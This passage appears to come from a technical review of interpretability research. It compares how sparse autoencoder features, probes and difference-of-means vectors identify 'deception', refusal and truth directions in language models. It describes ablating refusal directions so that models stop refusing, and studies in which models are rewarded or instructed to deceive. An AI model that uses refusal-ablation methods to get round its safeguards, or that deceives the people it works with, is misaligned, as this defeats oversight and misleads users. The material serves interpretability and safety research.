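The simplest method uses the decoder vector of one feature as the concept direction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) choose the feature by how well its activity predicts the topic of labelled forum posts. Features chosen this way steered much better than those in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so poor selection explains part of the weak SAE results there. But the outcome also depended heavily on the settings of the selection score, which adds a source of variation besides the seed.

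Another method, averaging the decoder vectors of several selected features, can reduce the effect of the seed, but the best number of features may differ between runs. Suppose that a concept shifts activations in the plane to the east. In run A, the east feature responds most and gives the right direction. In run B, the north-east and south-east features respond equally, so sampling noise determines which of these two perpendicular vectors ranks first. Their average points east. In run A, however, averaging the top two features would mix the east feature with north or south, which do not respond to the concept.

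A denoised mean difference uses the SAE as a filter. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, keep the k features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. They rebuild every activation from those features, add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and compute a difference of means (or fit a probe) on the result. Let Δfⱼ be the difference in average activity for feature j. The difference of means is then

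v = δ − Σ Δfⱼdⱼ, summed over the features left out

where δ is the ordinary difference of means. If we keep every feature, we get δ whatever the seed. The seed matters only through the features that the filter drops.

| Construction | Choices that add variance |
|---|---|
| One feature | SAE seed, selection data, selection score |
| Average of several features | The same, plus the number of features and their weights |
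| Denoised mean difference | Contrast texts, the value of k, and the SAE seed through the dropped features |

It is less clear whether the filtering helps. Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B. The average success rate across concepts was 19.7% for the ordinary difference of means and 19.0% to 23.3% for the filtered versions, depending on k. Choosing the best k separately for each concept makes the gain look larger. They used an existing SAE for each model, so their results do not measure how much the filtered direction changes with the seed.

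### What it takes to claim "a deception feature"

A claim that a model has a deception feature could mean that one SAE contains a feature that responds to deception, or that the model itself uses that feature's direction as a unit. Evidence from a single SAE can support only the first, weaker claim, even when the feature has a good description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions could still score highly.

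Behavioural tests are better evidence, but they may not single out one feature. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, on a model that had to reveal or conceal a secret key. A feature counted as a deception feature if steering it flipped the model's response. This test found 112 such features, and the study used the 10 that occurred most often in its prompts. Steering shows that these vectors can change the behaviour, but not that retraining would give the same 112 features or the same top 10. This problem also applies to refusal features.

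This problem affects claims about detection less. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE features of Gemma-2-27B were not clearly better than raw activations for detecting deception. A detector can therefore use the raw activations directly, without relying on any particular dictionary.

Researchers could support the stronger claim by training several SAEs, applying the same selection rule to each, and comparing the chosen features' directions, activity and ablation effects. A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a feature reappears. If it reappears in all of five new runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its reappearance probability is 0.55. Raising that bound to 0.95 would require it to reappear in all of 59 runs. The runs also need different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed,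 so agreement between them may partly reflect that shared seed.

A single SAE training run misses many features that other runs find, so the absence of a deception feature from one SAE does not show that the model lacks a representation of deception.

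## Do different estimators find the same refusal direction?

Different estimators usually find different refusal directions, even in the same model. Two vectors can be 80 degrees apart and still each make the model start to refuse when added to its activations. The choice of prompts also changes the direction considerably, and affects ablation far more than steering.

### How Arditi and colleagues picked one direction

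The claim that a single direction mediates refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They took the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. A model with 32 layers and five such positions gives 160 candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little effect on other behaviour.

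The final tests used new prompts, so the selection does not make the result circular. But the result describes the best candidate in each model, not a typical one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that in many models, most candidates were not useful because their side effects were too large.

Arditi and colleagues called the chosen direction necessary because of the ablation results and sufficient because of the steering results. More than one direction can pass both tests. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 3. Harmful requests give the activation (2, 2) and harmless ones give (0, 0). Ablating the first coordinate of a harmful request leaves (0, 2), so the model no longer refuses, and adding (4, 0) to a harmless request makes it refuse. The second coordinate also passes both tests, although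 it is perpendicular to the first. So does the difference of means, (2, 2), which lies 45 degrees from each.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are harmless but impossible or unclear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference of means for each of 11 categories, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. Seven categories involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

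Joad and colleagues describe the typical cosine between categories as 0.4 to 0.6. In their full results for the model Gemma-2-9B, 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, 26 lie above it and 11 below. The values run from −0.06 to 0.92, and grouping the pairs shows a clearer pattern:

| Pairs of categories | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or content policy | 21 | 0.71 |
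| Both about impossible or unclear requests | 6 | 0.64 |
| One of each | 28 | 0.42 |

The source of the prompts may explain part of this. One of the seven safety categories comes from the same dataset as the four categories of impossible or unclear requests. Its average cosine with those four is 0.64, compared with 0.38 for the other six safety categories. Ten of the 11 directions were also computed by subtracting activations on the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably raises the cosines between them.

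Joad and colleagues checked whether the topic of the prompts could explain the differences. Each category covers many topics, so no single topic defines a category. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, recomputed the direction, and looked at the reasons the steered model gave for refusing. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the corresponding count by between −3 and +7, so the evidence that the directions track the kind of refusal comes mainly from one case.

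### Redrawing the prompts and changing their source

Sampling noise cannot explain the low cosines between categories. Joad and colleagues built a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones. They also drew 100 non-overlapping samples of 32 prompts per class, and the directions from these samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference. The samples apparently came from the same pool as the reference, but this hardly matters because 32 prompts are at most 0.4% of either class.

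More importantly, the reference direction contains almost no noise. If estimates from small samples each have a cosine of 0.96 with it, the cosine between two of them should be only about 0.96², or 0.92. Joad and colleagues report 0.92 for repeated estimates. However, another of their tables gives 0.92 instead of 0.96 for what seems to be the same comparison with the reference, which would imply a cosine of only 0.85 between two small-sample estimates.

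The large pool is a general collection of harmful requests, so the 0.96 does not measure how stable the 11 category directions are. Redrawn samples for those directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, but samples from the smaller categories overlap heavily. The hate speech category has only 47 prompts, so two samples of 32 share about 22 on average. By the earlier formula for overlapping samples, agreement between separate samples would still be about 0.93 or higher in every category, so the categories have different target directions.

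Changing the source of the prompts changes the direction more than drawing a new sample from the same source. Joad and colleagues built another reference direction from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar. Directions from the large pool had an average cosine of 0.70 with this reference, although the model, the estimator and the nominal contrast were the same.

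### Harmful requests and refused requests

A contrast between harmful and harmless instructions mixes differences in harmfulness and refusal, because the model usually refuses the harmful ones. Joad and colleagues separated the two by sorting prompts by both the request and the model's response. The last column of the table compares each contrast with the usual one, which is in the first row.

| Contrast | Agreement between repeated estimates | Cosine with the usual contrast |
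|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | 0.92 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The direction in the last row comes from a contrast that varies only whether the model refused, but it is almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. If the two directions were the same, noise at the level shown would still allow a cosine above 0.8. The usual direction therefore seems to depend heavily on what makes a request harmful, and much less on what happens in the model whenever it refuses.

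The other two contrasts don't isolate refusal perfectly either. The harmful requests a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, and the harmless requests it refuses may contain alarming words. The directions from these two contrasts had a cosine similarity of only 0.28.

### Why steering agrees where ablation does not

Although the 11 directions differ, steering with them has similar effects. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B with each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 85% of each set.

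Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect. When the researchers steered Gemma less strongly, the seven safety directions made it refuse 96–100% of the harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47–71%. The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. In Gemma, most safety directions led the model to cite harm or the law, while the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to cite its own limitations in all 25 refusals that the researchers classified. The pattern was weaker in Llama, which most often cited safety when steered with the latter direction.

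Geometry explains why differences between estimated directions are easier to see under ablation than under steering. Suppose refusal depends on how far an activation extends along some axis t, and an estimated direction has a cosine of c with t. Adding α units of the estimated direction moves the activation αc units along t, so a larger α can compensate for a poor match. Ablation has no adjustable strength, and it leaves 1 − c² of the original component along t. With c = 0.5, doubling α gives the full steering effect, but ablation leaves 75% of the component.

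The ablation results fit this account. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction built from safety prompts, Gemma stopped refusing most unsafe requests but still refused at least a third of the impossible or unclear requests. Ablating a direction built from a single category often removed few refusals in other categories. Ablating a direction built from all the categories removed refusals more broadly, which the researchers take as evidence of a shared component.

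That evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures in the main comparison match the best result among several ways of choosing prompts. For Qwen, the figure matches the result for a direction whose prompts all came from one dataset. Mixed sampling did much worse on average, though it still beat most of the single-category directions.

Redrawing the prompts also strongly affected ablation. In Qwen, five draws under the same sampling rule gave directions whose success at removing refusals differed by up to 47 percentage points. In Gemma, two directions built from equal numbers of prompts from one dataset, but filtered differently, had almost opposite ablation results. But using up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32 changed Gemma's steering results by at most 4 percentage points, so a team that tested only steering would have concluded that its directions were interchangeable.

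Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for shared structure. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, about 880 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many features were active at all. If fewer than 1,000 were active more often on refused prompts, features with a difference of zero would fill the rest of the list, and the same inactive features could appear in every category.

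Their steering test is better evidence. They averaged the decoder vectors of the ten highest-ranked features in each category, and steering with the average made Gemma and Llama refuse more. Random sets of ten features had much weaker effects.

### Four estimators on unanswerable questions

Most of the directions above were computed as a difference of means. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared several estimators on one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and one kind of refusal. Of 784 factual questions, the model refused 147, answered 402 wrongly and got the rest right. Kazei then looked for a direction that separated the refusals from the wrong answers, using the activation just before the reply.

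Kazei obtained directions in four ways:

- He subtracted the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for refusals.
- He trained a logistic probe to tell the two apart.
- He chose one feature of a sparse autoencoder that was active on every refusal.
- He optimised a vector to make the model's first word one that usually opens a refusal, such as "As".

The probe and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.46, an angle of 63 degrees. This fits the earlier account of why estimators differ. The difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane where the activations vary most, while the probe gave less weight to that plane. The other comparisons gave these results:

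| Directions compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature and optimised vector | 0.64 | 50° |
| Probe and optimised vector | 0.22 | 77° |
| Probe and SAE feature | 0.16 | 81° |

Some of the disagreement comes from how Kazei fitted the probe. He first reduced the activations to 16 principal components, which meant the probe's cosine with the SAE feature could not exceed 0.37, an angle of at least 68 degrees. He also used activations from after the model's final normalisation step, while the SAE used activations from before it. When he fitted another probe to activations from before normalisation, it classified about as well as the original, but its cosine with the original was only 0.49.

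Changing the questions also changed the direction, more than switching from the probe to the difference of means did but less than switching to the SAE feature or the optimised vector. All 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended, so Kazei refitted the probe without the 156 wrong answers about earlier events. The new probe had a cosine of 0.33 with the old one. Some of the difference may be noise, but the contrast had also changed. The original probe could use the age of the event to separate refusals from wrong answers, while the new one could not because all its questions were about recent events.

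### Why most of the refusals were incomplete

Despite these angles, steering with the probe, the SAE feature or the optimised vector could make almost every reply begin like a refusal. Kazei tested each on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding the vector once, just before the reply. Strong enough steering along the probe direction raised the share of replies that began with a typical refusal word from 10% to 97–100%. Yet a language model that judged the whole replies classified only 30% as refusals. Results for the SAE feature and the optimised vector were almost the same, with up to 30% of replies classified as refusals.

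Steering determined the first word of the reply but not what followed. Refusals in this model nearly always begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but an answer can begin the same way. In one of Kazei's examples, the steered model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for a film.

Kazei confirmed this by forcing the first word of the reply without changing any activations. When the first word was "As", 37% of the replies were refusals, and when it was "No", 27% were. With 30 questions, these rates are not clearly different from the 30% that steering produced. Three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels gave refusal rates of at most 13% at the strengths he used for the main comparison.

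The same distinction affects other steering studies. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so their test could count replies that begin with such a phrase and then answer the question. But they steered the model throughout the reply, which may make such replies less common. Joad and colleagues found that, on replies where their three annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same label as the annotators 90% of the time and a trained classifier did so 96% of the time.

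Kazei's SAE results also suggest that a refusal direction can partly track a style of language. Besides the feature for the opening word, he found features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology, all more active on refusals than on wrong answers. But the model did not apologise when it refused, and steering along the apology feature produced no "Sorry" or "Oops" at the start of 60 replies. So a feature can reliably indicate refusal without producing the words it seems to represent. The SAE came from the base model and explained only half of the variance in these activations, so it may have missed other relevant features.

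These results may not apply to refusals of harmful requests, because Kazei did not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction. The results also vary between models. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate steering turned 30–40% of wrong answers into full refusals, compared with 3–20% for two random directions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the test had only 12 wrong answers, and strong steering in either direction increased refusals, which suggests that the increase came from the strength of the steering rather than its direction.

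### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by training vectors to cause refusals when added, prevent them when ablated, and otherwise leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones, in which every direction should meet these conditions. A cone contains all the weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors, with no negative weights. In the two-coordinate example above, every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes both tests, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone.

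They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, although the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew. Some perpendicular vectors can therefore each control refusal. But two directions picked at random from a cone are usually not perpendicular, because each combines the cone's basis vectors using weights that are never negative. Their average cosine would be 0.81 in two dimensions and 0.70 in five. Joad and colleagues' average cosine of 0.71 between safety categories could therefore come from noisy copies of one direction or from different members of a cone. The only evidence against noisy copies is the high agreement between redrawn samples.

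Perpendicular directions need not work independently. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, then ablated each in turn. Ablating either one reduced the component along the other in later layers. Each layer computes its output from the activation it receives, so removing one direction early can change how much later layers add along the other.

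They therefore also searched for directions where ablating one leaves the activations' components along the others unchanged at every layer. They found several, and each affected refusal more than random directions did. In one Gemma model, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, but ablating more difference-of-means directions from different layers did not. This is evidence of more than one mechanism, though the independence test covers only one token position and only the components along the chosen directions.

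The optimised vectors are not fully independent of the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues trained them on example replies generated by steering or ablating with the difference-of-means direction, so the vectors were all trained to reproduce that direction's effects. Their similar effects are therefore unsurprising, but the training doesn't explain why such different vectors can produce them. This training method may also have hidden other mechanisms, as the researchers acknowledge.

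### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Another way to look for the refusal direction is to compare a model's activations with those of its base model. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, did this for three models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. He computed the change in activation for each harmful prompt and took the direction that accounted for most of the total squared change. He then compared it with the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts in the trained model, the contrast Arditi and colleagues used. The table gives the absolute cosine between the two directions, averaged across layers.

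| Contrast | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with chat formatting minus base model without it | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| The same, with chat formatting in both models | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| The same, minus the average change on harmless prompts | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the format barely affects the cosine, because training changes the activations for all prompts in similar ways and this shared change dominates the result. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts removes the shared change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

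Some of the agreement in the last row follows from the algebra. If we average the final contrast over the harmful prompts, we get

δ(trained) − δ(base)

where each δ is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The direction Nakamura was trying to recover is δ(trained) itself. If the base model did not distinguish the two kinds of prompt at all, the average contrast would match it exactly. If δ(base) were half as long as δ(trained) and perpendicular to it, their cosine would still be 0.89. High values therefore do not show that two independent methods found the same direction. The lower value for Qwen could mean that its base model already separated harmful from harmless prompts, or that the changes varied more between prompts.

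Nakamura's ablation test used the second contrast in the table, not the third. In Gemma, removing only the leading direction eliminated nearly all refusals, although that direction had an average cosine of only 0.39 with the difference of means. In Llama, removing the leading direction had little effect, and removing the second had almost none. Removing random subspaces of the same size left refusals mostly intact in all three models. However, Nakamura detected refusals by keywords and checked the results against a language model's judgement only for Llama. Removing a direction that training adds to all prompts could disrupt Gemma's usual phrasing, so Gemma may not have complied every time the keywords were missing.

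### What survives a change of estimator

The most robust finding is that adding a suitable vector can make a model start to refuse. This holds for differences of means, probes, SAE features and optimised vectors, and for several model families. But the estimators differ in how long the added vector must be. In Kazei's experiments, adding a vector about a fifth as long as the activation made the model open with a refusal in 97% of cases with the optimised vector, 64% with the SAE feature and 29% with the probe. Comparing the estimators at a single length could therefore make them look either equivalent or very different, depending on the length chosen.

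Interpretations of a direction are much less robust. A vector can be interpreted by passing it through the model's output layer to see which words it makes more likely. For Kazei's probe, the ten most favoured tokens were all versions of "as". The difference of means also favoured "as", but its other leading words included "current", "currently" and "present", which relate to the timing of the question. A researcher with only the probe might conclude that the direction represents the start of a refusal, while one with only the difference of means might think it represents recent events.

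The side effects of an intervention also depend on the estimator. Wollschläger and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In all seven models, ablating the difference of means lowered the score more than ablating the optimised vector did. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference of means and to 56.7 with the optimised vector. About half of any apparent link between refusal and truthfulness in that model would therefore come from the choice of estimator.

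## Do truthfulness directions agree across datasets, layers and methods?

Truth directions agree fairly well across topics when the statements are simple and the data used to extract them contains both affirmative and negated sentences. They agree much less across layers, prompts and harder tasks. Few studies have compared the vectors that different methods extract from the same statements.

A truth direction separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Truth here is different from honesty, since a speaker can sincerely repeat a falsehood. *The Geometry of Truth* limits "truth" to the factual correctness of simple, uncontroversial sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The paper excludes answers to questions, insincere opinions and errors that a prompt asks for.

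### Why probes failed on the word "not"

Early truth probes worked on affirmative sentences but failed on sentences containing "not". They may have learned something that tracks truth only in affirmative sentences, such as how probable the text is. *The Geometry of Truth* measured how truth correlates with the probability a large Llama 2 model gives a sentence, using 1,496 sentences about the locations of cities and their negations. The correlation was 0.85 for the affirmative sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, though that makes the sentence false.

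The direction that separates true from false also differed between the two sets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. A general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false in every sentence, while a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, reverses when the sentence contains a negation. We can write an activation as

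a = m + τ t_G + τp t_P

where m is the average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | τ | p | Sign along t_G | Sign along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | + | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan. | − | + | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan. | + | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in France. | − | − | − | + |

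In the two affirmative rows, the signs along t_G and t_P are identical, so no amount of affirmative data can separate the two directions. The difference of means depends on which rows we use:

- Affirmative sentences alone give 2(t_G + t_P).
- Negated sentences alone give 2(t_G − t_P).
- Equal numbers of both give 2t_G.

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and h, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is

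(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

This is close to −1 when t_P is much longer than t_G, 0 when they are equally long, and close to 1 when t_G is much longer. If t_P is longer at first and t_G gradually becomes the longer one, the axes would go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, as they do in the Llama model. This would also explain why the probes failed, because a direction extracted from affirmative sentences ranks false negated sentences above true ones whenever h is greater than g.

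Adding a few negated sentences reduces t_P but does not remove it. If a share s of the sentences are affirmative, the difference of means is 2[t_G + (2s − 1)t_P]. With 80% affirmative sentences, t_P still has 60% of the weight it has when all sentences are affirmative. Two datasets with different shares of negation therefore have different target directions, even if each contains equal numbers of true and false statements.

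The sign table also suggests a simpler interpretation of t_P. Its sign is positive exactly when the sentence pairs a city with its own country, so it may represent how closely the words are associated rather than whether the sentence is true. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, its lead author acknowledged that the general direction, t_G, might also combine several simpler features, though it carried over to new topics, types of statement and final punctuation.

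### How the balance changes with depth

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted logistic probes to the last token's activation at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Its main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. They began to rank negated statements correctly in the middle layers. Accuracy on held-out plain statements would not have revealed this failure, because it was near its maximum in the same layers where the probes failed on negated statements.

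Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, the formula above gives a cosine between the affirmative and negated directions of about −0.6 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12.

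Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property. The two-component formula can still hold at other layers, but with components of different lengths. Any claim about a truth direction therefore needs to specify the layer, because the conclusion about whether the direction handles negation could reverse at a different one.

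### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements progressively harder. They used statements about exactly how many cities in a list were in one country, and equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, truth became linearly readable at later layers than it did for plain facts.

Probes also transferred poorly to these tasks. With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting, and probes were almost perfect. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Most of the drop in the achievable score came between two cities and three. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

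The score of 0.82 shows that longer lists have a usable truth direction that differs from the one for short lists. The evidence is weaker for the hardest arithmetic. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on held-out examples. A low cosine between this probe's direction and other truth directions would show little, because the probe has barely found a truth direction to compare. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the pattern.

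### Asking the model to judge the statement

Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:". For the simple factual tasks, probes trained on the two formats were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so noise in fitting is unlikely to explain the difference between the two formats.

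Control prompts suggest that the request for an answer changes the direction more than the question does. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were highly aligned with those from bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, the cosine similarities to the bare-statement directions were low in most layers, though not as low as with the real question.

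The real question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts, but the nonsense sentence did not. At layer 25, probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to the simple factual tasks without instructions, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with them. In the Gemma models, the improvement was instead clearest for probes trained on counting. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that background information can also move truth directions, and that it moves them more when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

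### Why another study found more agreement

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
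| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested each model at a single layer, chosen for how well it separated true from false statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 in the base model and layer 13 in the chat model. Both are close to the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two components equally strong. Near that point, small differences between topics could decide whether a probe scores above or below 0.5, which may explain the four successes out of six. Weaker models may also complete the same shift at a later layer. Testing every layer would show whether capability changes the final representation or only the depth at which it appears.

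Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements transferred well to compound statements, exam questions and trivia. For these tests they trained the probes on affirmative and negated statements together, which should cancel most of t_P. On exam questions, these probes generally did better than probes trained on such questions. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe judged correct raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and discarded about a fifth of the answers.

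The two studies also set different standards. Poulis and colleagues treat an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists as a failure, but it would pass Bao and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. Bao and colleagues' results are evidence of a truth signal that carries over to many kinds of question, but an AUROC slightly above 0.5 does not show that two datasets share a direction.

How well a truth direction transfers also depends on where the false statement appears. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer formats where the lie comes earlier. Bao and colleagues put the answer being tested at the end, so their results don't cover this case.

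### Good transfer with cosines near zero

A probe can also transfer almost perfectly to another dataset when its vector seems unrelated to that of a probe trained on that dataset. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes in Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world, yet the ordinary cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets.

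Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the probes. The activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and training penalized large weights only very weakly, so the low cosines may mostly reflect noise along directions that hardly affect any score. Fitting two probes to separate halves of one dataset would test this.

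Even one layer can contain several useful truth directions. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all perpendicular to each other, were each accurate across the datasets. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest. Accuracy on many topics is therefore not enough to show that a direction is "the truth direction".

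More varied training data makes a shared direction easier to find. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and found that their variety mattered more than the number of examples. But variety does not guarantee that a direction will influence the model's answers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Ying and colleagues found that steering with most dataset-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced it.

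### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Even a large training set can make truth impossible to distinguish from another property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival, using a letter code that changes on every trial.

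With an ally, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer. A probe trained on ally trials to detect the true bit therefore gets the same labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer, so the two fits give the same vector. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The sign table has the same structure, with affirmative sentences corresponding to allies and t_P to the prescribed answer.

With a rival, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are always opposite. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to one. A probe with an AUROC near zero for truth would therefore detect the prescribed answer almost perfectly, even though its low truth score could look like evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

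Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. The table shows their AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

| Model and behaviour towards rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving, always false | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving, always false | 0.056 | 1.000 |
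| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive, false 80% of the time | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gives rivals the same answer whatever the bit | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gives rivals the same answer whatever the bit | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The true bit was linearly readable in every case. The last two rows show that training on allies does not always produce a probe for the prescribed answer. The labels allow either outcome, so which one occurs depends on the activations and the fitting method.

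In four models rewarded for deceiving, the final-layer cosine between the two kinds of probe ranged from 0.53 to 0.59. Under the two-component formula, the cosine between t_G + t_P and t_G is g/√(g² + h²), so the prescribed-answer component would be about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the truth component, long enough to reverse the ranking on rival trials. This estimate is rough because the formula describes differences of means, whereas Jayabahu used logistic probes.

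Training on both kinds of trial also doubled the number of examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe might read a stored copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu used a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in a later layer. A token copied from the prompt would probably have been readable earlier, since the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it.

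### Freezing a direction or fitting it again

Refitting a probe for every prompt can make the model's representation seem to change when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu tested this on one Llama model with 15 versions of the instruction about rivals. He fitted a truth probe to ally trials under one version, froze it, and applied it to rival trials under the other 14. He also fitted a new probe to each version's ally trials.

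The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986. Perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials therefore did not show which property either probe would track on rival trials. Differences in deception rate don't explain the spread, since two versions with rates of 80.3% and 80.5% gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

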